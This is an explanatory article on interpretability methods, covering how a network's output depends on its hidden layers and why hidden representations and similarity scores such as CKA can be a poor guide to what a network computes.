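# How far a deep network's output depends on its hidden layers, and what that means for layer-by-layer explanation

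## What it means for an output to depend on a layer

A deep neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through many layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, transforms it with weights set by training, and passes the result on. The layers between input and output are the hidden layers, and the vector a hidden layer produces for a given input is its activation, or representation, of that input. Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour from what happens inside it, and much of it studies one hidden layer at a time. For example, a researcher might train a classifier on the activations of layer 15, delete that layer, or add a vector to its activations. All of this presupposes that the network's output depends on layer 15. But "depends on" has several meanings. One holds for every layer by construction, while the others can fail even for a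 layer that looks important.

### Layers, blocks and the residual stream

In the simplest design, the layers form a chain, and each layer after the first receives only the output of the layer before it. In *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) write such a network as a composition of $L$ functions, $f = f^{(L)} \circ \dots \circ f^{(1)}$. The activations at layer $l$ are the result of applying the first $l$ functions to the input.

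Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, work differently. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the architecture as follows. An embedding turns each token into a vector, a series of blocks follows, and an unembedding turns the final vector into scores for the next token. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information from one token position to another, and then an MLP (a small feed-forward network), which works on each position separately. Neither replaces the vector it receives. Each computes something from that vector and adds the result to it:

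$$h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is what arrives at layer $l$, and $f_l$ covers everything the layer does, including the rescaling of its input that most transformers apply first. Some papers count a whole block as one layer and others count its two halves separately, but the formula has the same form either way. Written out from the start, it gives

$$h_L = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1(h_1) + \dots + f_{L-1}(h_{L-1}),$$

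so the last vector is the embedding plus the sum of everything the layers have added. This running sum is the residual stream.

Discussions of "what layer 15 does" tend to merge two terms in the formula. The state at a layer, $h_l$, is everything that has accumulated in the stream up to that point. The layer's update, $f_l(h_l)$, is only what that layer adds. An update stays in the sum unless a later layer removes it, and Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and attention heads do remove earlier contributions by writing out their negative. But *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that layer 30 of an ordinary transformer cannot look up the output of layer 3 separately, because it receives only the sum.

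Some recent models depart from the simple formula. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with a widened residual stream and learned matrices that mix its parts between layers. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes one that replaces the plain sum with "attention residuals", a weighted mixture of earlier outputs with weights computed for each token. *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) describes the full version of that scheme, in which every layer has direct access to the embedding and to each earlier layer's output. The rest of the network can then use more than the vector entering layer $l$, so the state at that layer has to include every stored output that later layers can still access.

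### Why dependence on the whole state is trivial

In a plain chain of layers, the activation at any layer determines the output, because the remaining layers compute the output from that activation alone, using fixed weights. The same holds for a residual network if the state includes the vectors at all token positions, since attention in later layers draws on other positions.

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, prove this for standard transformers and then check it. They ran a small language model on "What language is spoken in France?" and, at a chosen layer, swapped in the residual stream from a run on "What is the capital of Australia?" Whichever of the 30 layers they chose, the model answered "Canberra", and its output distribution exactly matched that of the Australian prompt. A second model with 24 layers gave the same result. The experiment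 could hardly have come out otherwise, so it is better read as a check on an identity than as a discovery about these two models. The paper also reports an apparent exception in Gemma 3 4B, where most attention layers cover only a window of recent tokens. Recomputing everything from the residual stream failed in this model, and accuracy on a sentence-completion benchmark fell from 49.2% to 25.0%, about the level of guessing. The recomputation had left out the window and the position numbering that goes with it. Both are fixed rules of the architecture and carry no information about the particular text, so the failure does not count against the proof.

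The proof does not show much, because it also covers layer 0, where the state is the embedded input. Saying that the output depends on the state at layer 15 therefore means no more than that the output depends on the input. The claim is true of every layer, so it gives no reason to single out any of them.

Dependence on a layer's update is another matter. Suppose a researcher deletes the update of layer $k$. The state $h_k$ then passes on unchanged to layer $k+1$, and every later layer works on an altered state, $h'_l$ in place of $h_l$. The final state changes by

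$$-f_k(h_k) + \sum_{l>k} \left[ f_l(h'_l) - f_l(h_l) \right].$$

The first term is the direct loss. The sum is the response of all the later layers, which may increase the damage or offset part of it. Researchers call this offsetting self-repair. The architecture does not determine how large the total will be. It could be close to zero for one layer but large enough to ruin the output for an adjacent one, and it could vary between inputs. How far an output depends on a layer's update therefore has to be measured.

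### Four questions about a layer

Much of the confusion in this area comes from running together four questions, each of which calls for its own evidence.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it | What a "yes" leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Is the information present at the layer? | A trained readout recovers it from the activations | Whether any later computation uses it |
| Does the network use it? | Altering that information, and as little else as possible, changes later activations or the output in the way its content predicts | Which operation the network performs with it |
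| Is the layer's update necessary? | Ablation: replacing the update with zero, an average or another uninformative value | What the update contributed |
| Would changing the state change the output? | Activation patching (inserting values from another run) or steering (adding a chosen vector) | Whether the network makes such changes in ordinary running |

Information about the prompt is, in a literal sense, almost always present at every layer. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that for practically all weight settings, before and after training, two different prompts never give exactly the same final state at the last token. That final state is a function of the states at any earlier layer, so those must differ too. The researchers ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions. They also wrote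 an algorithm that rebuilds the prompt from one layer's states, a token at a time, by trying candidates until one reproduces the observed vector. Whatever the prompt determines is therefore present at every layer in this broad sense. For example, if the prompt contains a large number, the number's prime factors are present in the embedding, before the network has computed anything.

A useful notion of presence has to be narrower. In *Use and usability*, a review that spans philosophy, neuroscience and computer science, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish carrying information from carrying it in a usable format. For example, the retina's output contains the identity of the object in view, but only further processing makes that identity easy to read off. Processing cannot add information about the input, and on this view a large part of what a network's layers do is make existing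 information more accessible. Researchers commonly test for a usable format by checking whether a linear probe (a linear classifier or regression trained on the activations) can recover the property. The choice of a linear readout is an assumption about what later layers can extract, and a different readout may give a different answer.

Similarity scores, which compare how two layers arrange the same set of inputs, also use only activations. Klabunde and colleagues warn that representations that look similar can still produce different outputs, and that networks with similar outputs can have dissimilar representations.

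Later computation in a network may not use all the information that an observer can decode from it. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make this distinction one of their principles for inferring mechanisms, and they give examples. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, yet only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Language models encode grammatical properties that their training task did not require. Hu and colleagues propose selectively removing or changing the information and checking whether the later computation changes as expected. In their view, even a positive result shows only that a component matters (its causal relevance), not what operation it performs (its causal role).

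*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to show why decoding cannot replace intervention. Suppose a probe accurately predicts from a layer's activations whether a chatbot will refuse a request. Refusal may originate in that layer, or an earlier layer may encode another concept that affects both the activations and the refusal, so that the two correlate without either causing the other. The probe would be equally accurate in both cases. Replacing the activations can distinguish them. If refusals change, the researcher may conclude that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism.

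Replacing the entire state always carries over the donor's answer, as in the Canberra experiment, so informative experiments replace only part of it, such as one token position, direction or component. Even when replacing a part at one layer produces the expected answer, that doesn't show that the layer computed the answer by itself. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words to make "Prize" more likely. If researchers give the model random words and restore only the neuron's original value, the model predicts "Prize" again. Restoring the neuron is sufficient because its original value already reflects the information the head copied, but the head was necessary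 in the original run.

### Redundancy: why single removals understate dependence

Ablation, which removes a layer's update, seems to be the most direct test of whether an output depends on that layer. If the output changes, then the rest of the network, left as it was, could not produce the same output without the update. An unchanged output is much harder to interpret, as a very small function can show.

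Let $y = \max(a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the contributions of two components and both equal 1. Removing a component means setting its contribution to 0.

- Remove $a$, and $y = \max(0, 1) = 1$.
- Remove $b$, and $y = \max(1, 0) = 1$.
- Remove both, and $y = \max(0, 0) = 0$.

The two components are redundant: removing either one has no effect, but removing both wipes out the output. Anyone who tested them one at a time would conclude that $y$ depends on neither, although it depends on nothing else. Raising $a$ to 2 still raises $y$ to 2, so showing that a component is unnecessary does not show that changing its state would leave the output unchanged.

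Philosophers call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, retells a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and it shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so taking away one throw would have made no difference, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle. *Representation in large language models* (2025) applies this to experiments on networks, concluding that a component may have had a role even if intervening on it leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

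Hu and colleagues describe a real case in mice. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, activity in the motor cortex of both hemispheres predicts that movement. When researchers briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity soon returned to the normal pattern, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. Either hemisphere could maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which experiments on only one side would not have revealed.

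The obvious remedy is to remove components in combination, but a network with 32 layers has 496 pairs of layers and more than four billion subsets. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest also starting from the broken condition and restoring one component at a time, which takes fewer runs. Restoration tests whether a component is sufficient, whereas removal tests whether it is necessary, and neither result implies the other. With $a = b = 0$, restoring either one brings $y$ back to 1, so restoration detects both. But if $y = \min(a, b)$, the output needs both contributions, so restoring only one leaves $y$ at 0, even though removing either from the intact network takes $y$ from 1 to 0.

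How often real networks resemble $\max(a, b)$ is debatable. Mueller argued in 2024 that redundancy was common in trained networks, but that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components push towards the same output, their contributions usually add up, so removing one noticeably changes the output. The effect of exactly zero in the example is therefore an extreme case. A milder version is likely to matter more in practice, where the response levels off once one component is active, so a second adds little and each looks minor when tested alone.

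### Why the choice of question matters in practice

Someone who monitors a model, for instance by checking its activations for signs of a harmful request, mainly needs a readout to be able to recover the relevant information. Whether the network uses that information is secondary at first, but it becomes important when conditions change. On unfamiliar prompts or after further training, a signal that plays no part in producing the behaviour can stop predicting it without any drop in the model's performance.

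Someone who edits or steers a model needs to know that changing the activations will change the output as intended, and preferably in no other way. High probe accuracy does not show this. Joshi and colleagues point to cases where a linear probe predicts a property well but steering along the same direction does not reliably change behaviour. They also describe ablations that suppress a behaviour on the test prompts but prove brittle on other kinds of prompts.

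Explanation requires the strongest claim about dependence. Saying that a model refuses *because of* what happens at layer 15 means claiming that the information is there, that later layers use it, and that no parallel route would have produced the same refusal without it. If there is such a route, the explanation has to identify it. An engineer who wants a smaller and faster model only needs to know whether deleting layer 15 changes the outputs. If it doesn't, the engineer can delete the layer, whether it did nothing or duplicated what other layers do. But a researcher can't conclude from the same experiment that layer 15 contributed nothing, because its contribution may have been duplicated elsewhere, as the $\max(a, b)$ example shows.

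## Why the same function can have different hidden representations

Klabunde and colleagues warn about a mismatch between representations and outputs, and this mismatch can be complete. A network's function is the output it gives for every possible input. A few lines of algebra show that two networks can have exactly the same function with different hidden layers, or identical hidden layers with different functions.

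### Three small networks

A two-layer linear network multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get the hidden layer, $h = W_1x$, and then multiplies $h$ by a matrix $W_2$ to get the output. Its function is therefore the product $W_2W_1$. For any invertible matrix $Q$,

$$W_2W_1 = (W_2Q^{-1})(QW_1),$$

because $Q^{-1}Q$ is the identity. A network with weights $QW_1$ and $W_2Q^{-1}$ gives the same output as the original for every input, but its hidden layer is $Qh$ instead of $h$. Whatever $Q$ does to the hidden layer, the readout weights undo.

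Suppose the input consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the target is $y = x_1$.

| Network | $W_1$ | $W_2$ | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | identity | $[1\;\;0]$ | $(x_1,\ x_2)$ | $x_1$ |
| B | $\mathrm{diag}(1, 10)$ | $[1\;\;0]$ | $(x_1,\ 10x_2)$ | $x_1$ |
| C | identity | $[0\;\;1]$ | $(x_1,\ x_2)$ | $x_2$ |

Network B is network A with $Q = \mathrm{diag}(1, 10)$. The compensating step leaves $W_2$ unchanged because it only divides the second readout weight by 10, and that weight is already 0. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $x_2$ accounts for half of the variance in A's hidden layer and about 99% (100/101) in B's. Anyone who described B from its hidden layer would say that it mainly tracks $x_2$, even though $x_2$ has no effect on B's output.

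Network C has the same hidden layer as A but fails the task completely, because its readout does not use $x_1$. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that similar representations guarantee similar function, where "function" means what a readout could extract from the layer. A and C have the same function in this sense, since a new readout could get $x_1$ from C as easily as from A.

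Some properties of a hidden layer are the same for every choice of $Q$. If a linear probe with weights $w$ recovers a property from $h$, then a probe with weights $Q^{-\top}w$ recovers it equally well from $Qh$. Distances, angles and shares of variance generally change, unless $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, which preserves all of them. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) propose the rule that a quantity belongs to the particular weights, and not to the model, if it can be altered by a change of weights that preserves the function. By this standard, "99% of the variance is $x_2$" is a fact about B's weights only. It may still matter, because damage affects B differently from A, as shown below.

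### How much of this freedom real networks have

Nonlinear functions between layers rule out most choices of $Q$. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, list the choices that remain for common designs. Many networks use ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. In these networks, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, so a stretch like network B's is still possible. With tanh, another common choice, one can flip the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. One can also reorder the neurons in any layer that applies the same nonlinearity to each of them.

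Attention allows more variation in hidden representations. It compares tokens by taking dot products between query and key vectors, so any invertible linear change to the queries has no effect on the output if the keys change to match. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves a similar result for the value and output matrices, which determine what a head copies and where it writes the result. Only their product affects the output, as with $W_2W_1$.

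The residual stream of a transformer is more restricted. *QuaRot* (2024) states a theorem that one can rotate the activations between blocks without changing the output, if one adjusts the neighbouring weights to compensate. This works because RMSNorm, the rescaling step in many language models, divides each vector by its length, and a rotation doesn't change length. The learned scales that usually accompany RMSNorm have to be moved into the neighbouring weights first. Network B's stretch would change the length, so it does not carry over in the same way. An older rescaling step, LayerNorm, also subtracts the mean, which a rotation can change, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to rewrite such models in an equivalent RMSNorm form.

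Engineers already use this freedom to choose among representations. *ConQuR* (2026) uses rotations to make activations easier to round to a few bits. At full precision, the rotated model computes the same function as the original, but rounding degrades it less.

The claims a researcher can safely make therefore depend on which part of the network they measure. Yao and colleagues point out that changing the queries and keys together, so that the changes compensate for each other, leaves the residual stream untouched and so gives no reason to distrust angles measured there. It does give reason to distrust angles between query vectors, because such a change can alter them at will. Rotating the residual stream also preserves its angles but mixes its coordinates, so a claim about "dimension 512 of the residual stream" depends on the choice of axes.

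### Which solutions fix the similarity structure

The algebra shows that many hidden layers are possible for a given function, but not how they differ. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) derived formulas for all the optimal weights of two-layer linear networks trained to minimise squared error, and picked out four classes. In the table, $X$ is the matrix of training inputs and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

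| Class of solution | Requirement beyond optimal training error | Do the training data fix the similarity structure? |
|---|---|---|
| General linear | None | No |
| Least-squares | Smallest $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$ | No |
| Minimum representation-norm | Smallest $\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | Yes |
| Minimum weight-norm | Smallest $\lVert W_1\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2$ | Yes |

The similarity structure of a hidden layer is the matrix of dot products between the hidden vectors of every pair of training inputs. In the general and least-squares classes of solution, this matrix can be almost anything. For a task in which a network places items in a hierarchy, Braun and colleagues found optimal weights for which the items' hidden vectors, when plotted, form the shape of an elephant. They call such representations task-agnostic. In both minimum-norm classes, the hidden vectors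 can still be rotated or reflected, but the similarity matrix is unique, which makes the representation task-specific. The matrix differs between these two classes. In the hierarchy task, it reproduces the hierarchy in minimum representation-norm solutions, while in minimum weight-norm solutions it mixes the hierarchy with similarities among the inputs. The two kinds of solution coincide if the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable.

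Networks A and B are both least-squares solutions. Neither has minimum norm, because both carry $x_2$ into the hidden layer unnecessarily. A network with $W_1 = \mathrm{diag}(1, 0)$ would drop it in the first layer.

Better generalisation can't explain why a network would end up with a task-specific representation here, because error on new data depends only on the product $W_2W_1$, which $Q$ does not change. Robustness to input noise can't explain it either, since the noise adds an expected loss proportional to $\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2$. Least-squares solutions minimise that loss, but their hidden layers are almost unconstrained.

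Noise in the weights is different because it strikes each layer separately. Suppose the second readout weight drifts from 0 to 0.1. Network A now outputs $x_1 + 0.1x_2$, a small error. Network B outputs $x_1 + x_2$, because the same drift multiplies an activation ten times as large. The network that dropped $x_2$ still outputs $x_1$. In general, errors in the readout weights grow with the hidden activations, and errors in the first-layer weights grow with the readout weights they pass through. With suitably scaled noise and $P$ training examples, Braun and colleagues show that the expected loss is

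$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2 + c\right),$$

where $c$ does not depend on the choice among optimal weights. Apart from constants, this is exactly what minimum representation-norm solutions minimise, so only they are optimal under this kind of noise. A network that has to tolerate it as well as possible cannot afford large irrelevant signals, and that requirement fixes the similarity structure.

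These differences affect comparisons between hidden layers. Braun and colleagues randomly changed the weights of small networks while keeping them optimal. A linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon failed, although the networks' output never changed. They also used linear regression, a common method in neuroscience, to test how well one network's activations predict another's. The score depended more on which classes the two networks belonged to than on whether they computed the same function.

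All these proofs are about linear networks. To see whether the results hold more widely, Braun and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They altered one network until its activations for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted digit for any training image. Keeping the predictions the same is a weaker condition than preserving the function, because the scores behind the predictions could still change.

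A second set of simulations changed networks in four ways that leave the output on the training data unchanged: rescaling neurons, duplicating them, adding neurons with no outgoing weight, and changing weights on input directions that never vary in the data. Input noise hurt only the networks with changed weights on unused input directions. Weight noise hurt the other three kinds, but it hurt duplicated networks least because the noise partly averaged out. The trade-offs from the linear theory therefore also appear in nonlinear networks, at least in ones that researchers modified by hand. Nobody has fully described the solutions of nonlinear networks, so the table above has no nonlinear counterpart.

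### What ordinary training makes prominent

Braun and colleagues put the elephants in their networks' hidden layers deliberately, but ordinary training can also produce hidden layers whose largest signals are a poor guide to what the network computes.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a four-layer network to report two features of lists of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. The network learned to report both features perfectly on test data, and both had the same role in the last hidden layer, where each determined one output. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one about 5%, according to *Representation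 biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a review of these experiments.

The small signal here matters as much to the task as the large one, whereas the largest signal in network B was useless. Variance is therefore an unreliable measure of how much a signal is used, which is a problem for the many methods that rely on it. Principal component analysis, for example, summarises a layer by the directions in which its activations vary most. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions, the network still computed the easy feature perfectly but performed at chance on the hard one, and it needed at least four directions to do better. A plot of the top two would wrongly suggest that the network computes only the easy feature.

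Part of the gap arises because networks usually learn the easy feature first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The rest seems to arise because a hard feature can be computed in several ways. For example, a network can check that exactly one of two inputs is on by testing for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods produce different intermediate results, and therefore different activations. When the researchers counted variance from every pattern of the four relevant inputs, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first.

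The bias towards easy features is common but not universal. In one experiment, plain image classifiers represented colour most strongly, as expected, but residual networks represented shape more strongly, even though they too had learned colour first. In small networks trained with Adam, a popular optimiser, moderate dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training) slightly reversed the bias.

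In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) found that how a network was produced had an even larger effect on its hidden representations. Their networks take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so one picture shows the output for every input, and each hidden neuron's activity can also be drawn as a picture. One network, which outputs a skull, had evolved in Picbreeder, a search with no fixed target. The researchers trained another network to produce the same skull using stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to reduce error. The two networks' hidden pictures looked nothing alike. The evolved network tended to represent each regularity once and reuse it, while the trained one split it into disconnected pieces. These are toy networks, but few experiments can check so completely that two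 networks have the same function.

### A limiting case: computing on encrypted data

All the features so far could be read by a simple method, once one knew what to look for. Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show that features need not be readable in this way. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data without decrypting them. Each step produces a new encrypted result, which decrypts to what the same step would have given on the original data.

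For example, in a simplified scheme, the key is a secret odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit $m$, which is 0 or 1, we add a small random even number and a random multiple of 101. Both $714 = 1 + 6 + 7 \times 101$ and $409 = 1 + 4 + 4 \times 101$ are therefore encryptions of 1. To decrypt, we take the remainder after division by 101, which is odd if $m$ is 1 and even if $m$ is 0.

- Adding the encrypted numbers gives 1,123, whose remainder is 12. That is even, so the decrypted result is 0, the sum of the two bits modulo 2.
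- Multiplying them gives 292,026, whose remainder is 35. That is odd, so the decrypted result is 1, the product of the two bits.

These two operations are enough to build any logical circuit, provided the small random parts do not grow past 101. The hard feature from the experiment above would need only three additions. The encrypted numbers look unrelated to the bits they stand for. For example, 714 is even and 409 is odd, although both stand for 1. A linear probe would find little in these numbers, even though the system would use the bits at every step.

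This argument shows only what is possible. Lampinen and colleagues do not suggest that trained networks encrypt anything, and they note that such schemes are too slow for many practical uses. But the argument does show that we can't conclude a system doesn't compute with a feature just because no simple readout finds that feature in a hidden representation.

### Why trained networks are not arbitrary solutions

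Someone who accepts all the algebra can still defend studying hidden layers by arguing that training does not choose $Q$ at random, and some theory supports this. Braun and colleagues note that their results fit the view that gradient descent implicitly favours certain solutions, such as those with small norms. Ziyin and Chuang (2025) go further in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, which covers deep linear networks with fixed matrices before and after the trained layers. They use the same $Q$ argument to show that almost all optimal networks have hidden layers that do not match each other's. But stochastic gradient descent behaves roughly as if it also penalised large gradients. Changing $Q$ changes this penalty but not the error, so the penalty singles out one solution, up to rotation. Any two networks trained this way then have matching layers, apart from rotation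 and scale, even if they differ in depth or received differently transformed inputs. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025) reports this effect in two six-layer linear networks, which were trained separately on randomly transformed MNIST images and ended up aligned at every pair of layers.

However, Ziyin and Chuang show that weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, breaks the match. This is compatible with Braun and colleagues' finding that small weights fix the similarity structure, because that finding concerns networks trained on the same data. That structure depends on the statistics of the inputs, so networks that receive transformed inputs need not share it. Ziyin and Chuang also explain that even the layers within one network match because the intermediate layers do little meaningful computation. For real models, they cite an alignment of about 0.2, compared with 1 in their theorem.

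Evidence from large models is mixed as well. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis holds that more capable models converge on a shared representation, even across images and text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that wide and deep models score as more similar partly by chance. Correcting for this by comparing each score with scores from randomly mismatched inputs removed most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry, but models still agreed on which inputs are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also found agreement at a larger scale, in the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs, but much less agreement on the distances themselves. Training therefore constrains which inputs are related in the hidden layers more than it constrains the variances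 and distances that many analyses rely on.

A and B differ only in scale, but differences between hidden layers can also be informative, because two networks may give the same answers by different algorithms. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hand-coded six ways of checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They generated 100 variants of each, all at least 96% accurate, and used the similarity of the hidden layers to measure how hard it was to tell two algorithms apart. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, the sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 among themselves and 0.01 against the counting ones. Comparing many variants of each algorithm thus revealed a difference that accuracy did not, whereas a difference between a single pair of networks might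 be incidental.

The prominent easy feature and the faint hard one both had a causal role in the network's output. Lampinen and colleagues showed this by taking the difference between the activations that go with a feature's presence and its absence, and adding multiples of it to the last hidden layer. This flipped the network's answer about the easy feature for every test item without changing any answer about the hard one. The same method worked for the hard feature, with smaller changes, unless the multiples were extremely large. Researchers could still miss other features, because they can only run such a test on features they have already found, and the usual ways of finding them favour whatever varies most.

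## Comparing layers by the similarity of their activations

Researchers usually compare layers with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues applied it to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). If layers 15 and 20 of a network score as very similar, the layers between them may have done little, and the output may hardly depend on them. However, CKA uses only activations, so it can miss differences in how later layers use them. In residual networks, neighbouring layers also score as similar even when each adds something new.

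### How CKA compares two layers

Take $n$ inputs and write their activations at one layer as a matrix $X$, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Let $Y$ be the same for another layer, which may have a different number of neurons, and subtract the mean from every column. The matrix $XX^\top$ then contains the dot product between each pair of inputs, which is the layer's similarity structure. Linear CKA treats $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ as two long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them. This works out as

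$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

Rotating or reflecting a layer's activations, reordering its neurons, or multiplying every activation by the same number does not change the score, but stretching some directions more than others does.

Kornblith and colleagues chose these invariances in response to an older family of measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds pairs of directions, one in each layer, along which the activations correlate as strongly as possible, and averages the correlations. Its score stays the same under any invertible linear change, including stretches. A measure with this invariance generally can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, even though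 the invariance seems reasonable because the next layer's weights can undo such changes. Kornblith and colleagues also argued that the relative size of directions carries information, because networks trained from different random starting weights develop similar large components.

A third option is orthogonal Procrustes distance, the squared distance that remains after rotating one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible.

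CKA gives most weight to directions with high variance. When two layers share a direction, CKA multiplies its variance in one layer by its variance in the other, so a direction with ten times the variance in both layers counts about a hundred times as much. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, CKA would therefore mostly compare how two layers represent the easy feature, and the hard feature would have little effect on the score.

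### The scores for networks A, B and C

Networks A and B compute $x_1$, while C has the same hidden layer as A but outputs $x_2$. Suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are uncorrelated and both have variance 1. A's hidden layer is $X$, and B's is $Y = X\,\mathrm{diag}(1, 10)$. Leaving out a factor of $n$ that cancels, $X^\top X$ is the identity, $Y^\top X$ is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 10)$ and $Y^\top Y$ is $\mathrm{diag}(1, 100)$, so

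$$\mathrm{CKA}(A, B) = \frac{1^2 + 10^2}{\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}\,\sqrt{1^2 + 100^2}} \approx 0.71.$$

The table also gives the other two measures. The Procrustes distance requires scaling both layers to the same overall size first, and then ranges from 0 (identical) to 2.

| Pair | Same output? | CCA | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| A and C | No | 1 | 1 | 0 |

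All three measures treat A and C as identical, because none of them includes the readout. CKA and Procrustes also separate A from B, even though A and B compute the same function. The score of 0.71 is close to the lowest that stretching can produce with two inputs, but wider layers can score far lower. With 100 whitened inputs, stretching a single unused direction pushes CKA towards 0.1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows more generally that scaling or duplicating neurons changes how heavily each shared part counts, so even an exact match in a looser sense does not guarantee a high raw score.

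### Whether similarity tracks function

These cases are possible, but trained networks might avoid them, and Kornblith and colleagues found encouraging evidence. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image classifier from different starting weights and, for each layer, looked for the most similar layer in another copy. With CKA, this was the corresponding layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 15.1% for the best CCA variant. In transformers, the gap largely disappeared, and all the measures worked reasonably well.

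They also made an image classifier eight times deeper by repeating its layers, which lowered its accuracy. More than half of the deeper network's layers had activations very similar to the last layer's. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, its accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. High similarity did coincide here with layers that didn't improve the simple classifier's accuracy, but this network had no residual connections.

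Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, set a stricter standard, under which a good measure responds to changes that affect function (sensitivity) and ignores changes that don't (specificity). They tested three measures on BERT, an early transformer language model.

To test specificity, they compared copies of BERT trained from different random seeds. A CCA variant called PWCCA gave a larger distance between layer 7 of two copies than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same copy. CKA did better, distinguishing layer 7 of the other copy from layers 4 and 10 of the same copy.

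To test sensitivity, they deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, until the damaged layer differed from the original by more than the last layers of two models with different random seeds differ from each other. They also measured how well a linear probe could still tell positive from negative film reviews. The probe's accuracy was 80% before any components were deleted, and guessing would give 50%.

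| Measure | Components deleted before the change stands out | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA therefore missed most of the loss, as its steep weighting would suggest. Ding and colleagues then computed rank correlations between the measures and differences in function. When they measured function by probe accuracy across layers and seeds, the correlations for CKA and Procrustes were between 0.86 and 0.91. But probe accuracy shows only what an observer can read from a layer. For a test closer to the model's own behaviour, they used 100 copies of BERT that shared their initial training but had different seeds in a second, task-specific stage. These copies varied widely in accuracy on a set of unusual sentences. Correlations with that accuracy fell to 0.46 for CKA and 0.57 for PWCCA. When the seeds of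 the initial training also varied, no measure had a correlation above 0.25.

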